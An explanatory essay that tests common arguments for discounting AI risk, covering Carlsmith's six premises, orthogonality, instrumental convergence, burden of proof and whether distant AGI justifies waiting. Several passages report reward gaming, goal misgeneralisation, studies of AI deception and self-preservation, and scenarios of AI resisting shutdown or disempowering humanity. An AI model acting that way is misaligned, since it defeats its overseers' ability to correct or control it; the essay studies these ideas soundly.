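# Common arguments for discounting AI risk, and whether their premises support their conclusions

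## What is being dismissed when AI risk is dismissed

In June 2016 the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gave a TEDSummit talk on AI risk, the risk that people lose control of advanced artificial intelligence or misuse it, causing a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), has had more than six million views. Harris said that one of the things that frightened him most was what AI researchers say to be reassuring, and he gave two examples. The most common reassurance was that all this is 50 or 100 years away. One unnamed researcher had likened worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison that the computer scientist Stuart Russell credits to the AI researcher Andrew Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). The other reassurance was that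 the machines will inevitably share our values because they will be extensions of us, implanted in our brains. Harris rejected the first as a non sequitur and the second because a free-standing superintelligence looks easier to build than one that works as part of a brain.

Sam Harris's case rests on three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in a physical system, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are probably nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, presents these as grounds for thinking superintelligent AI is inevitable. They leave open whether such a machine would be dangerous. Harris argues that it could be by comparing people to ants. Nobody hates ants, but builders kill them without a thought when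 an anthill is in the way, and a machine far more competent than people, with goals only slightly different from theirs, might treat people similarly. Much of the dispute is about this step from intelligence to danger.

### The case in five premises

Writers on the subject set out the full case in different ways. Most dismissals attack something close to this:

1. People will build AI systems that match or beat human experts at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
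2. Some of these systems will pursue goals, in the sense that they make plans and carry them out using a model of how the world works.
3. The goals of some of them will differ from ours in ways that matter.
4. Such a system, or a large number of them, could prevail over people who tried to correct it or turn it off.
5. Separately, people could use very capable AI to do catastrophic harm on purpose.

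The argument that rests on premises about capability, goals, misalignment and power fails if any one of them is false. Misuse is a second route to harm. It requires capable AI and a person with bad intentions, but the AI need not have goals of its own. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the literature the same way in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separating accidents and misuse from AI that pursues goals against human interests.

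Two terms come up constantly in arguments about capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a human expert at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all of them. The chain does not strictly depend on either. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the version that philosophers discuss most, requires three properties. The first is advanced capability, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes as beating the best humans at *some* set of tasks that confer significant power today. The second is agentic planning. The third is strategic awareness, which means that the system's model of the world is good enough to work out, about as well as a person could, what would follow if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off.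 So an argument that no machine will ever do *everything* a person can do may be correct without refuting the chain. The same is true of arguments against the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that an AI able to improve itself could do so faster and faster. Swoboda and colleagues include it in their reconstruction of the case, but Carlsmith's premises do not mention it.

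Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is failing to do so. It can fail in two well-documented ways. The first is that developers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its trainers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release, and it learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. The second is that the reward is fine, but the system learns some other goal that happened to go along with it in training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests where keys were plentiful. Thorstad, a critic of the case for AI risk, grants examples like these but insists that none comes close to the degree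 of misalignment a catastrophe would need.

The orthogonality thesis, named by Bostrom (2012) in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is the standard reply to the hope that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see what is worth wanting. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so the thesis can hold even if there are moral truths that a fully *rational* agent would act on. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complex goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis blocks the inference from "very intelligent" to "well-meaning", but because it is only about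 which minds are possible, it gives no reason to think that the machines people actually build will have bad goals.

Instrumental convergence is the further claim that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Russell argues that a machine with an objective will fail at it once someone switches the machine off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whether or not anybody gave it a survival instinct. Bostrom originally argued that because these intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects to this inference. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, since he also cares about other people and the law. Even an agent that pursues power need not pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering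 humanity. Carlsmith's conclusion requires the much stronger claim that agents would go that far, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish it.

Carlsmith argues from six premises: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties above; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) this will scale to the disempowerment of all humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. He makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of their probabilities and cannot be higher than the lowest of them. A critic therefore only needs to show that one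 premise is improbable, and the critics Thorstad surveys choose different ones. Some doubt that anyone can build such systems by 2070. Some ask what exactly "disempowerment" would mean. A few deny that a future without human beings would be a catastrophe, for instance on the grounds that adding happy people who would otherwise never have existed does not make the world better.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It grades 19 empirical studies of eight properties that would contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and persuasion. It rates the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight, "speculative" for autonomous replication, because two studies point opposite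 ways, and "weakly implausible" for situational awareness. These labels grade the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "probably not". The most common problem was that the experiments were too artificial to support conclusions about real use. The systems tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier. Experts' views on how likely loss of control is vary widely, as the law blog Inside Privacy reports in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. An argument for dismissing the risk can therefore fail without making the case for the risk any stronger.

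"Prevailing" also covers more than a machine takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 paper on what control is, argues that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it.

The misuse premise assumes much less, because it does not depend on what a machine wants. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. They add that language models can give many more people access to expert knowledge about pathogens. Solving alignment would not remove the problem and could make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) observes that a fully aligned AGI pursues human goals by definition, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power.

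### Five conclusions, from strongest to weakest

People who discount AI risk may be concluding quite different things:

1. There is no risk.
2. The risk is very small.
3. The risk is real but needs no action now.
4. The risk is real but other things come first.
5. The risk is real and people will handle it in the normal course of events.

"No risk" is very hard to establish, because it requires breaking the chain at some point and also ruling out misuse. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, considers deliberate malice the sceptic's worst problem, because one can argue that a particular accident will not happen, but it is hard to see what would stop someone from designing a dangerous AI on purpose. He is a committed advocate of the case for AI risk and calls some of his opponents deniers, so his survey is more useful as a catalogue of arguments than as a judgement of them. A careful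 critic would more naturally say that the risk is "very small". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that the idea of AI getting out of control and destroying humanity was very unlikely and speculative.

The other three conclusions concern what to do, and each requires different evidence. Someone who says "no action now" needs a view on both when the danger will arrive and how long the preparations would take. "Other things come first" is a comparison, so it requires some account of those other things and a reason to think that attention to one takes attention from the other. "People will handle it" is a forecast about institutions. Russell attributes a version of it to the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who relies on the culture of safety in advanced societies.

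The conclusions on this scale do not strictly follow from one another. A very small chance of extinction might still call for action now, and a large risk might call for none if nothing would help. But anyone who reaches one of the last three conclusions has granted that there is something to deal with, which listeners often miss.

According to Swoboda and colleagues, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch urged people in 2023 to concentrate on known problems with AI, such as misinformation, biased data and the erosion of privacy, rather than speculative future ones. This is the fourth conclusion, that other things come first. Swoboda and colleagues use her remark, with others like it, to reconstruct a "Distraction Argument", which concludes that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI does today. That conclusion does not bear on whether the existential risk is real, and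 a person could accept every step of the argument while putting the chance of extinction at one in three. Yet the argument appears in a paper on popular arguments "against AI existential risk", so a reader will easily come away thinking that somebody has shown the risk to be absent or tiny, even if Kaltheuner made no mistake.

The labels people give themselves make the slippage worse. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) repeats the joke that ends Russell's chapter on the debate. In the joke, sceptics and believers both say that a few bright people should probably start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research. The only difference is that the sceptics mention the bright people first and the believers mention them last. In 2019, at least, some people on opposite sides nearly agreed on what to do.

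### Old and common forms of dismissal

Dismissals of this kind are older than the technology. Turing (1950) considered several objections to the idea that machines can think, including one he called "Heads in the Sand", which is that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. This objection treats how unwelcome something would be as a reason to believe it is impossible, and Turing did not think it substantial enough to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate," he wrote, suggesting that it might be found in the transmigration of souls. He added that people seldom express the thought so openly, though it affects most of those who consider the question, and that it is probably strong among intellectuals, who value thinking highly and are inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. Turing had some unease himself.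 Russell quotes him saying elsewhere that even if people could keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

Yampolskiy lists "Heads in the Sand" among more than thirty objections he collected from the literature. The label attributes a motive, though, and a person who wants comfort can still have a good argument.

In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell sorts dismissals into denial, deflection and instant solutions. Denial is the claim that the problem can't be real. People who deflect accept that the problem is real but say that nobody should try to solve it, because it is unsolvable, because something else is more important, or because it is best not to mention it. Instant solutions start with "But can't we just...?" Denial roughly corresponds to "no risk" or "very small", deflection to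 "not now" or "other things first", and instant solutions to "people will handle it". But someone who calls the problem unsolvable isn't discounting the risk, and may think it enormous.

Of Harris's two reassurances, merging with the machines is an instant solution under this scheme, and "Can't we just merge with the machines?" appears in Russell's list of flawed proposals for making AI safe. "There is plenty of time" is harder to classify. Taken literally, it is a deflection, because someone who says the problem is fifty years away admits that there is a problem. But Russell discusses Ng's remark among the forms of denial, and the choice of Mars helps explain why. Hardly anyone expects that people would even try to move billions of people to Mars, and a listener who accepts the comparison may come to think of superintelligence in the same way.

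## How to test an argument for dismissing AI risk

Testing a comparison like Ng's starts with working out what it is supposed to prove and writing it out as an argument. The next step is to ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises and, separately, whether the premises are true. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Many reassuring arguments have true premises but fail because the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

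1. Fix the conclusion. Choose among the five set out above. The usual mistake is to let an argument for one of them count as an argument for another.

2. Write out the premises, one claim to a line. This goes wrong when a word changes its meaning between lines. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a 2024 essay by one of the pioneers of deep learning, complains that people who say AI lacks "true" intelligence mix up how a machine works with what it can do.

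3. Supply the missing premise, the unstated claim that the argument needs before its conclusion follows. There are usually several candidates, and the one to choose is the most plausible one that does the job. An absurd premise makes the argument too easy to knock down. An overly generous one can empty it of content: Swoboda and colleagues point out that if every harm from technology counts as "human frailty", it is trivially true that AI risk comes from human frailty.

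4. Look for a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. An invented case is enough against an argument that something *cannot* happen. If the argument only claims that something is unlikely, the case has to be reasonably probable too, and critics often forget this.

5. Check the premises against evidence, starting with the ones people actually dispute. It is easy to pile up support for a premise that nobody doubts.

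6. Work out how far the argument should move your estimate of the risk, or your plan for dealing with it. People tend to jump from "this seems right" to "so I can forget about it".

Testing an argument usually requires supplying premises that the speaker left out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI between 2018 and early 2026. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual premises, but left out about a third of their causal claims and over 40% of their value judgements. The models reconstructed the unstated premises by assuming that each speaker was trying to be coherent. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked.

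In the same study, about two-thirds of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk concerned causes or forecasts. Only 19% concerned present facts, half the share one would expect from how often the speakers relied on facts. So looking up what today's systems can do often won't help resolve the dispute.

### Two short arguments for practice

Russell collected some arguments he had read in articles or heard at conferences. One is that electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and didn't take over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI.

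If the conclusion is "no risk", as the wording suggests, the argument is invalid, even though both premises are true. Calculators could stay harmless while somebody later builds a machine that can plan, persuade people and write software, and that machine does great damage. In that case the premises would still hold, but the conclusion would be false.

The argument that superhuman AI will be harmless because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and harmless needs another premise. "If one superhuman machine is harmless, they all are" would make it valid, but nobody believes that. A fairer candidate is that future AI will share the features that kept calculators harmless. Calculators have one skill, pursue no goals, and have no picture of the world in which they operate. This premise also makes the argument valid, but whether it is true depends on what people will build. It is already somewhat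 doubtful, since goal-driven AI systems exist, as Bengio notes. The calculator does show that superhuman skill at a task isn't dangerous in itself, so anyone who infers danger from superhuman skill alone has skipped a step.

Another argument in Russell's collection is that machines have never killed millions of people, so, by induction, they never will. People have killed millions with machines, so the premise has to mean machines acting on their own. The atomic bomb is a counterexample to this kind of inference, because nobody had died from one before 1945 and a great many people had by the end of that year.

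The charitable version of the argument is that a long record without a disaster makes one unlikely, not that one will never happen. This is reasonable, but it leaves more risk than one might expect. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(n + 2) for the next trial after n trials without it. If each of the 70 years since AI became a research field counts as a trial, the chance for the coming year is about 1.4%. This isn't a serious estimate, because the rule assumes we know almost nothing else about the risk, but it shows that a record of this length can't support "never" by itself. The argument also depends on future machines being like past ones in the respects that matter.

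Serious sceptics make a better argument from history. Koçak and colleagues analyse an interview with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, who argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough and that advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. They contrast this with Yampolskiy's claim that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. LeCun's argument depends on the unstated premise that the historical pattern extends to failures from which nobody can recover. One can doubt that premise without thinking LeCun made a silly mistake.

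### How much risk a good argument leaves

Suppose an argument passes every test so far. You might still have missed something. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this implies for very unlikely disasters, using the safety of particle colliders as their test case. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *given that the report's reasoning is right*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

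P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is not. The last product in the formula is the residual risk, which exists because the reassuring argument may be wrong. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even a proof that catastrophe is impossible only shows that P(X|A) is zero, so the residual risk remains.

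Suppose the risk from AI is zero if a reassuring argument is sound and 10% if it isn't, with the 10% chosen only for illustration. Someone who is 80% confident in the argument should put the risk at 0 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, which is 2%. That is a large reduction, but 2% is still well above zero, and getting below 0.1% would take more than 99% confidence in the argument.

| Confidence that the argument is sound | Residual risk, if the risk is otherwise 10% | Residual risk, if the risk is otherwise 1% |
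|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Both inputs are hard to estimate. The estimate of the risk if the argument fails should not simply be one's worst fear, since an unsound argument can have a true conclusion and there may be other grounds for reassurance. Confidence in the argument is hard to judge because experts make serious mistakes even in mature sciences. Ord and colleagues cite the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. I don't expect arguments about machines that nobody has built yet to be more reliable than arguments in mature sciences.

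When an argument puts the risk at or near zero, allowing for error raises the estimate, because there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks they have proved that catastrophe is certain should lower their estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, the true risk could just as well be lower than an argument implies.

A second argument can greatly reduce the residual risk if it is independent of the first. With two independent arguments, each 80% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 4%, and if the risk is still 10% in that case, the residual risk is 0.4%. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider worked this way. Physicists argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay, that stable ones could not shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of very dense stars would still rule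 out a danger to Earth. Reassurances about AI are often less independent than they look, because several may share an assumption, such as that AI will remain a passive tool.

The formula doesn't determine what to do. Testing an argument for a conclusion such as "no action now" means asking what would happen if people followed the advice and the argument turned out to be wrong.

### Who has to prove what

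Bengio thinks that, with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Many sceptics think the burden of proof is on the people who say software might wipe out humanity, because that is an extraordinary claim. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. He says the only reply he generally gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

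Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the fullest defence of Bengio's side. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be about as harmful as a mistake can be, so Price sets an extremely high bar for dismissing it.

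But somebody could use this reasoning to demand almost anything by naming a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price and Bengio both reply that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe aren't tiny. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. This answers the charge only if such estimates are informative, and Bengio himself says they are subjective judgements that can't be the only basis for policy. I think the sceptics are right that high stakes don't excuse anyone from explaining how the disaster would come about. Ord and colleagues similarly concede that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping a pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it.

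*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) separates the legal burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading. In a criminal trial, the defendant may have to produce evidence of self-defence, but the prosecution then has to persuade the court that it wasn't self-defence. Applied to AI, this would mean that people who warn of catastrophe have to explain how it could happen and give some evidence for the steps. Once they have done that, anyone who dismisses the risk would have to do more than point out that the case is unproven.

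How convincing an argument must be also depends on the action someone is proposing. Funding some safety research does little harm if the worry is mistaken. Banning a technology that might cure diseases could do much more, so it calls for stronger evidence of danger. Price's own standard seems too strict as a general test. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. Starting from the illustrative 10% risk, we would have to be 99.9999% certain of an argument for it to bring the risk that low. No argument about a future technology could justify that much confidence, and a sceptic who lowers the estimate from 10% to 1% has still shown something important.

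### Mistakes that critics of the dismissals make

Russell himself says that the calculator and induction arguments "hardly merit refutation". That makes them good for practice, but a reader who refutes them learns very little about what a careful sceptic believes. Similarly, Yampolskiy observes that some sceptics have only encountered the weaker arguments for AI risk.

Correctly identifying a person's motives for holding a view also doesn't show whether the view is true. When a report from the AI100 project said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, Russell suspected tribalism. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price criticises, said that talk of all-powerful AI benefits technology companies. Motives matter more when the only support for a claim is somebody's word.

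The most tempting mistake is to treat a refuted dismissal as evidence of danger. In the formula, refuting an argument sets P(A) to zero and leaves P(X|not A). With the numbers used above, someone who had relied on the argument goes from 2% back to 10%, and no higher. (If many able people looked hard for a good reassurance and all failed, that might count for a little more.)

A safety argument can be faulty even when its conclusion is true, as appears to have been the case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Ord and colleagues describe how its safety case relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the collisions are, so the Earth's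 survival is weak evidence of safety. After correcting for this flaw, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. An influential earlier analysis had only put it below two in a billion.

### The published surveys of sceptical arguments

Several authors have collected and assessed the arguments for discounting AI risk, using quite different methods. In his 2021 survey, Yampolskiy aimed for coverage, sorting the objections into six groups (priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous) and giving short replies. These replies are too short to deal thoroughly with the best version of an objection. The grouping also prejudges some objections. For example, he lists "Majority of AI researchers is not worried" under "biased objections", although it is a factual claim that could be true and might be relevant evidence.

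In a 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify scepticism "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for a sceptical argument that is correct. This affects how they treat Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who said that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. They call this incorrect, arguing that AI is already harmful and will get more dangerous as it gets more sophisticated. But Shermer is right about any scenario that needs every step. To conclude that the overall risk is very small, he would still have to show that the steps are improbable and address misuse, and they could have asked him to do so.

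Swoboda and colleagues (*Ethics and Information Technology*, November 2025) cover only three arguments: the Distraction Argument, the argument that guarding against human frailty is enough, and the argument that people will have many chances to intervene. They write each one out as numbered premises and a conclusion, then question the premises. Of the three surveys, theirs comes closest to the procedure given here. They acknowledge its main limitation, which is that the reconstructions are their own. They don't claim that any particular critic would accept every line, so a flaw in a reconstruction may not be a flaw in what the critic meant.

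Another approach is to survey experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did this and found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may seek them out. We can't tell which from the correlation alone.

People who were already concerned about AI risk wrote most of this literature. Yampolskiy is a clear example, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. This doesn't make their criticisms wrong, but it affects which version of each argument readers see. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that sets out the sceptical position systematically, and they name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon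 as an exception. So for many common dismissals, an opponent wrote the most careful statement in print.

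## "There is plenty of time": does a distant date justify waiting?

People who say that AGI is a long way off rarely explain why that is a reason to do nothing yet. Suppose they are right about the date, at least as a best guess. Their argument is short:

1. AGI is decades away.
2. Therefore nobody needs to work on its dangers now.

The argument that safety work can wait because AGI is far off is invalid. If AGI arrives in fifty years and people need sixty to learn how to make it safe, the premise is true but the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise that the time left exceeds the waiting period plus the lead time, which is how long safety research, laws and institutions need before they are ready. Someone who wants to wait ten years when AGI is fifty years off is assuming that forty years of preparation will be enough.

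Harris had this in mind when he called the appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur". He told his audience twice that we have no idea how long it will take to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely. He is right that a distant date alone doesn't justify waiting, but he slightly overstates the point, because whether we can wait depends on both the date and how long safety will take. Not knowing how long safety will take is also different from knowing that it will take a long time. If we had good reason to think that safety would take ten years and AGI at least a hundred, it would be sensible to work on something else.

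Russell comes close to stating the missing premise when he says that the right time to worry depends on both when the problem will occur and how long it will take to prepare a solution. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he says, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

In his better-known analogy, as Harris tells it, an alien civilisation sends a message saying that it will arrive in 50 years and that we should get ready. In an earlier version, from May 2014, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined humanity replying, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". According to *Time*, the reply in *Human Compatible* is an automatic out-of-office message.

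The alien story is a good counterexample to inferring "do nothing" from "decades away" alone, but it is much less useful as an analogy for AI. The aliens are certain to arrive and are alarming from the start, so the story assumes the danger that a sceptic disputes. We couldn't postpone their arrival, whereas AI developers can choose to go more slowly. It also isn't obvious how we would prepare for visitors we know nothing about. A sceptic could reasonably say that most of the first decade's preparations would be wasted, which is close to Andrew Ng's point about Mars.

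### What Ng said about Mars

In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that the robotics site Robohub (2015) carried on 27 February, Ng said that he didn't work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason that he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that Mars might have a crowded colony in hundreds of years, with people dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He didn't know whether AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and said it was too far away for him to see how to work on it productively.

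He repeated the line at a conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) quotes him as adding that he didn't object to people starting committees to study the question, but didn't want to be on one. In his Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng wrote, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" and complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom".

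In the 2015 interview Ng was explaining his own choice of work, and his reason had as much to do with not knowing where to start as with distance. That is a good reason for an engineer to work on something else. The Quora answer is about what everybody should do, so it needs a much stronger premise, that hardly anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. It is easy to believe that the time left exceeds any plausible lead time if the danger is hundreds of years away, but much harder if it is decades away, which is how far off Ng put AGI in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*.

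Russell replies that Ng has the wrong analogy. Companies and governments are already putting enormous resources into building more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Which analogy fits depends on when the problem starts. Settlers need air on the day they land, and engineers can design the supply beforehand because they know what people need to breathe. Overpopulation builds up over generations, and the people living through it would know far more about the colony than we do. Ng's analogy fits better if AI becomes dangerous slowly, in ways that people can fix as they go, and Russell's fits better if the first very capable systems have to be safe when they arrive. Neither analogy shows which of these is true, and whether people would notice the danger in time is a separate argument.

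### An example with numbers

Let T be the number of years until AGI arrives, and S the lead time in years. Nobody knows either number, so we assign probabilities to a range of values for each. The probabilities below are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose AGI arrives in T years, where T is 5, 20 or 50 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Preparations take S years, where S is 5, 20 or 40 with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Assume T and S are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. People are unready if AGI arrives before the preparations are finished. This happens when T < S if work starts now, and when T < S + 10 if it starts in ten years.

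| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance of being unready if work starts now | Chance of being unready if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 years | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 50 years | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 22.5% | 50% |

Waiting ten years more than doubles the chance of being unready, even though the average of T is almost 24 years and a person with these beliefs could honestly say that AGI is probably decades away. If T and S took their most likely values, 20 and 5, starting in ten years would leave five years to spare. But most of the risk comes from cases where AGI arrives early or the lead time is long, and people ignore those cases when they plan around a single best guess for each.

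The jump is this large partly because of the round numbers. In 27.5% of cases T and S are exactly equal and the preparations finish just in time, so even one year's delay would raise the overall chance of being unready to 50%. With smoother distributions, the chance would rise gradually. Being unready also doesn't guarantee disaster, since people may get lucky.

Now suppose we knew that T was 50. The longest lead time is 40 years, so waiting ten years would be harmless, and the argument from distance would be sound. Waiting an eleventh year would raise the chance of being unready from zero to 20%. So a distant date can justify waiting, but only if we are confident of the date and have an upper limit on the lead time. Confident forecasts of when a technology will arrive have a poor record. According to an NZ Herald article about Russell, Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in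 1933, and Leo Szilard worked out how to release it the next day. Bengio says that he and most other AI researchers thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away until it appeared.

### How long laws and treaties take

Lead times of 20 or 40 years have some support, though they may look pessimistic. Bengio writes that legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place, and the history of nuclear weapons fits this. Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, twelve years after Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, almost 25 years after the bombings and about twice as long as the gap between the remark and the bombings.

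The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is often cited as a success. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning in 1974. Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. A law in a single jurisdiction can take less time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, though many of its duties start later.

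These intervals include years in which governments were unwilling to act, so they don't show how long drafting a treaty has to take. Governments can move fast when they want a rule and the rule is simple. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October. It bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon, where nobody had yet landed, and on Mars. So Ng's complaint that we haven't landed yet is no reason to put off settling some general principles. It has more force against detailed technical standards, because the people writing them need to know what they are regulating.

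### Why later work may be better

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made one of the clearest cases for waiting in a 2015 interview quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey. He said that proposing specific defences against AGI was like trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars", but he had no objection to raising awareness or scoping out the possibilities.

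In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2017) pressed Littman for his reasons. Littman expected AGI eventually but thought it was many breakthroughs away, and he concluded that nobody could do productive work on the risk yet. He worried that safety researchers were making consistent deductions without ever testing them against the world, so there was no way to tell whether they were making progress. He was happy to see people get better at specifying what they want from a machine, a problem he worked on himself, but he valued that work for today's systems and saw no use for it in making AGI safe.

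Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI safety researchers have published many papers, but this doesn't answer Littman, who doubted that such papers would turn out to help. A better reply is that researchers can now run some of the tests he wanted. The 19 studies of deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour that Uuk and colleagues graded are experiments on real systems, even if many of the experiments are artificial. How much this helps depends on whether AGI will resemble those systems. When Kaufman asked Littman what he would work on if AGI needed only more engineering of existing techniques, Littman struggled to answer because the idea was so far from what he believed. Anyone who thinks AGI is decades away *because* it needs new ideas can still make Littman's argument.

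The other reason to wait is that invested money grows. A fund that earns a few per cent a year after inflation can pay for twice as much work in two or three decades. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as cost-effectively as possible, grew much faster, by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Yet the paper's full title ends "why we should probably be spending more now". Savings can also disappear before anyone spends them. The paper lists the FTX Foundation among the philanthropic organisations with a crucial part to play, but the foundation's money vanished when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022.

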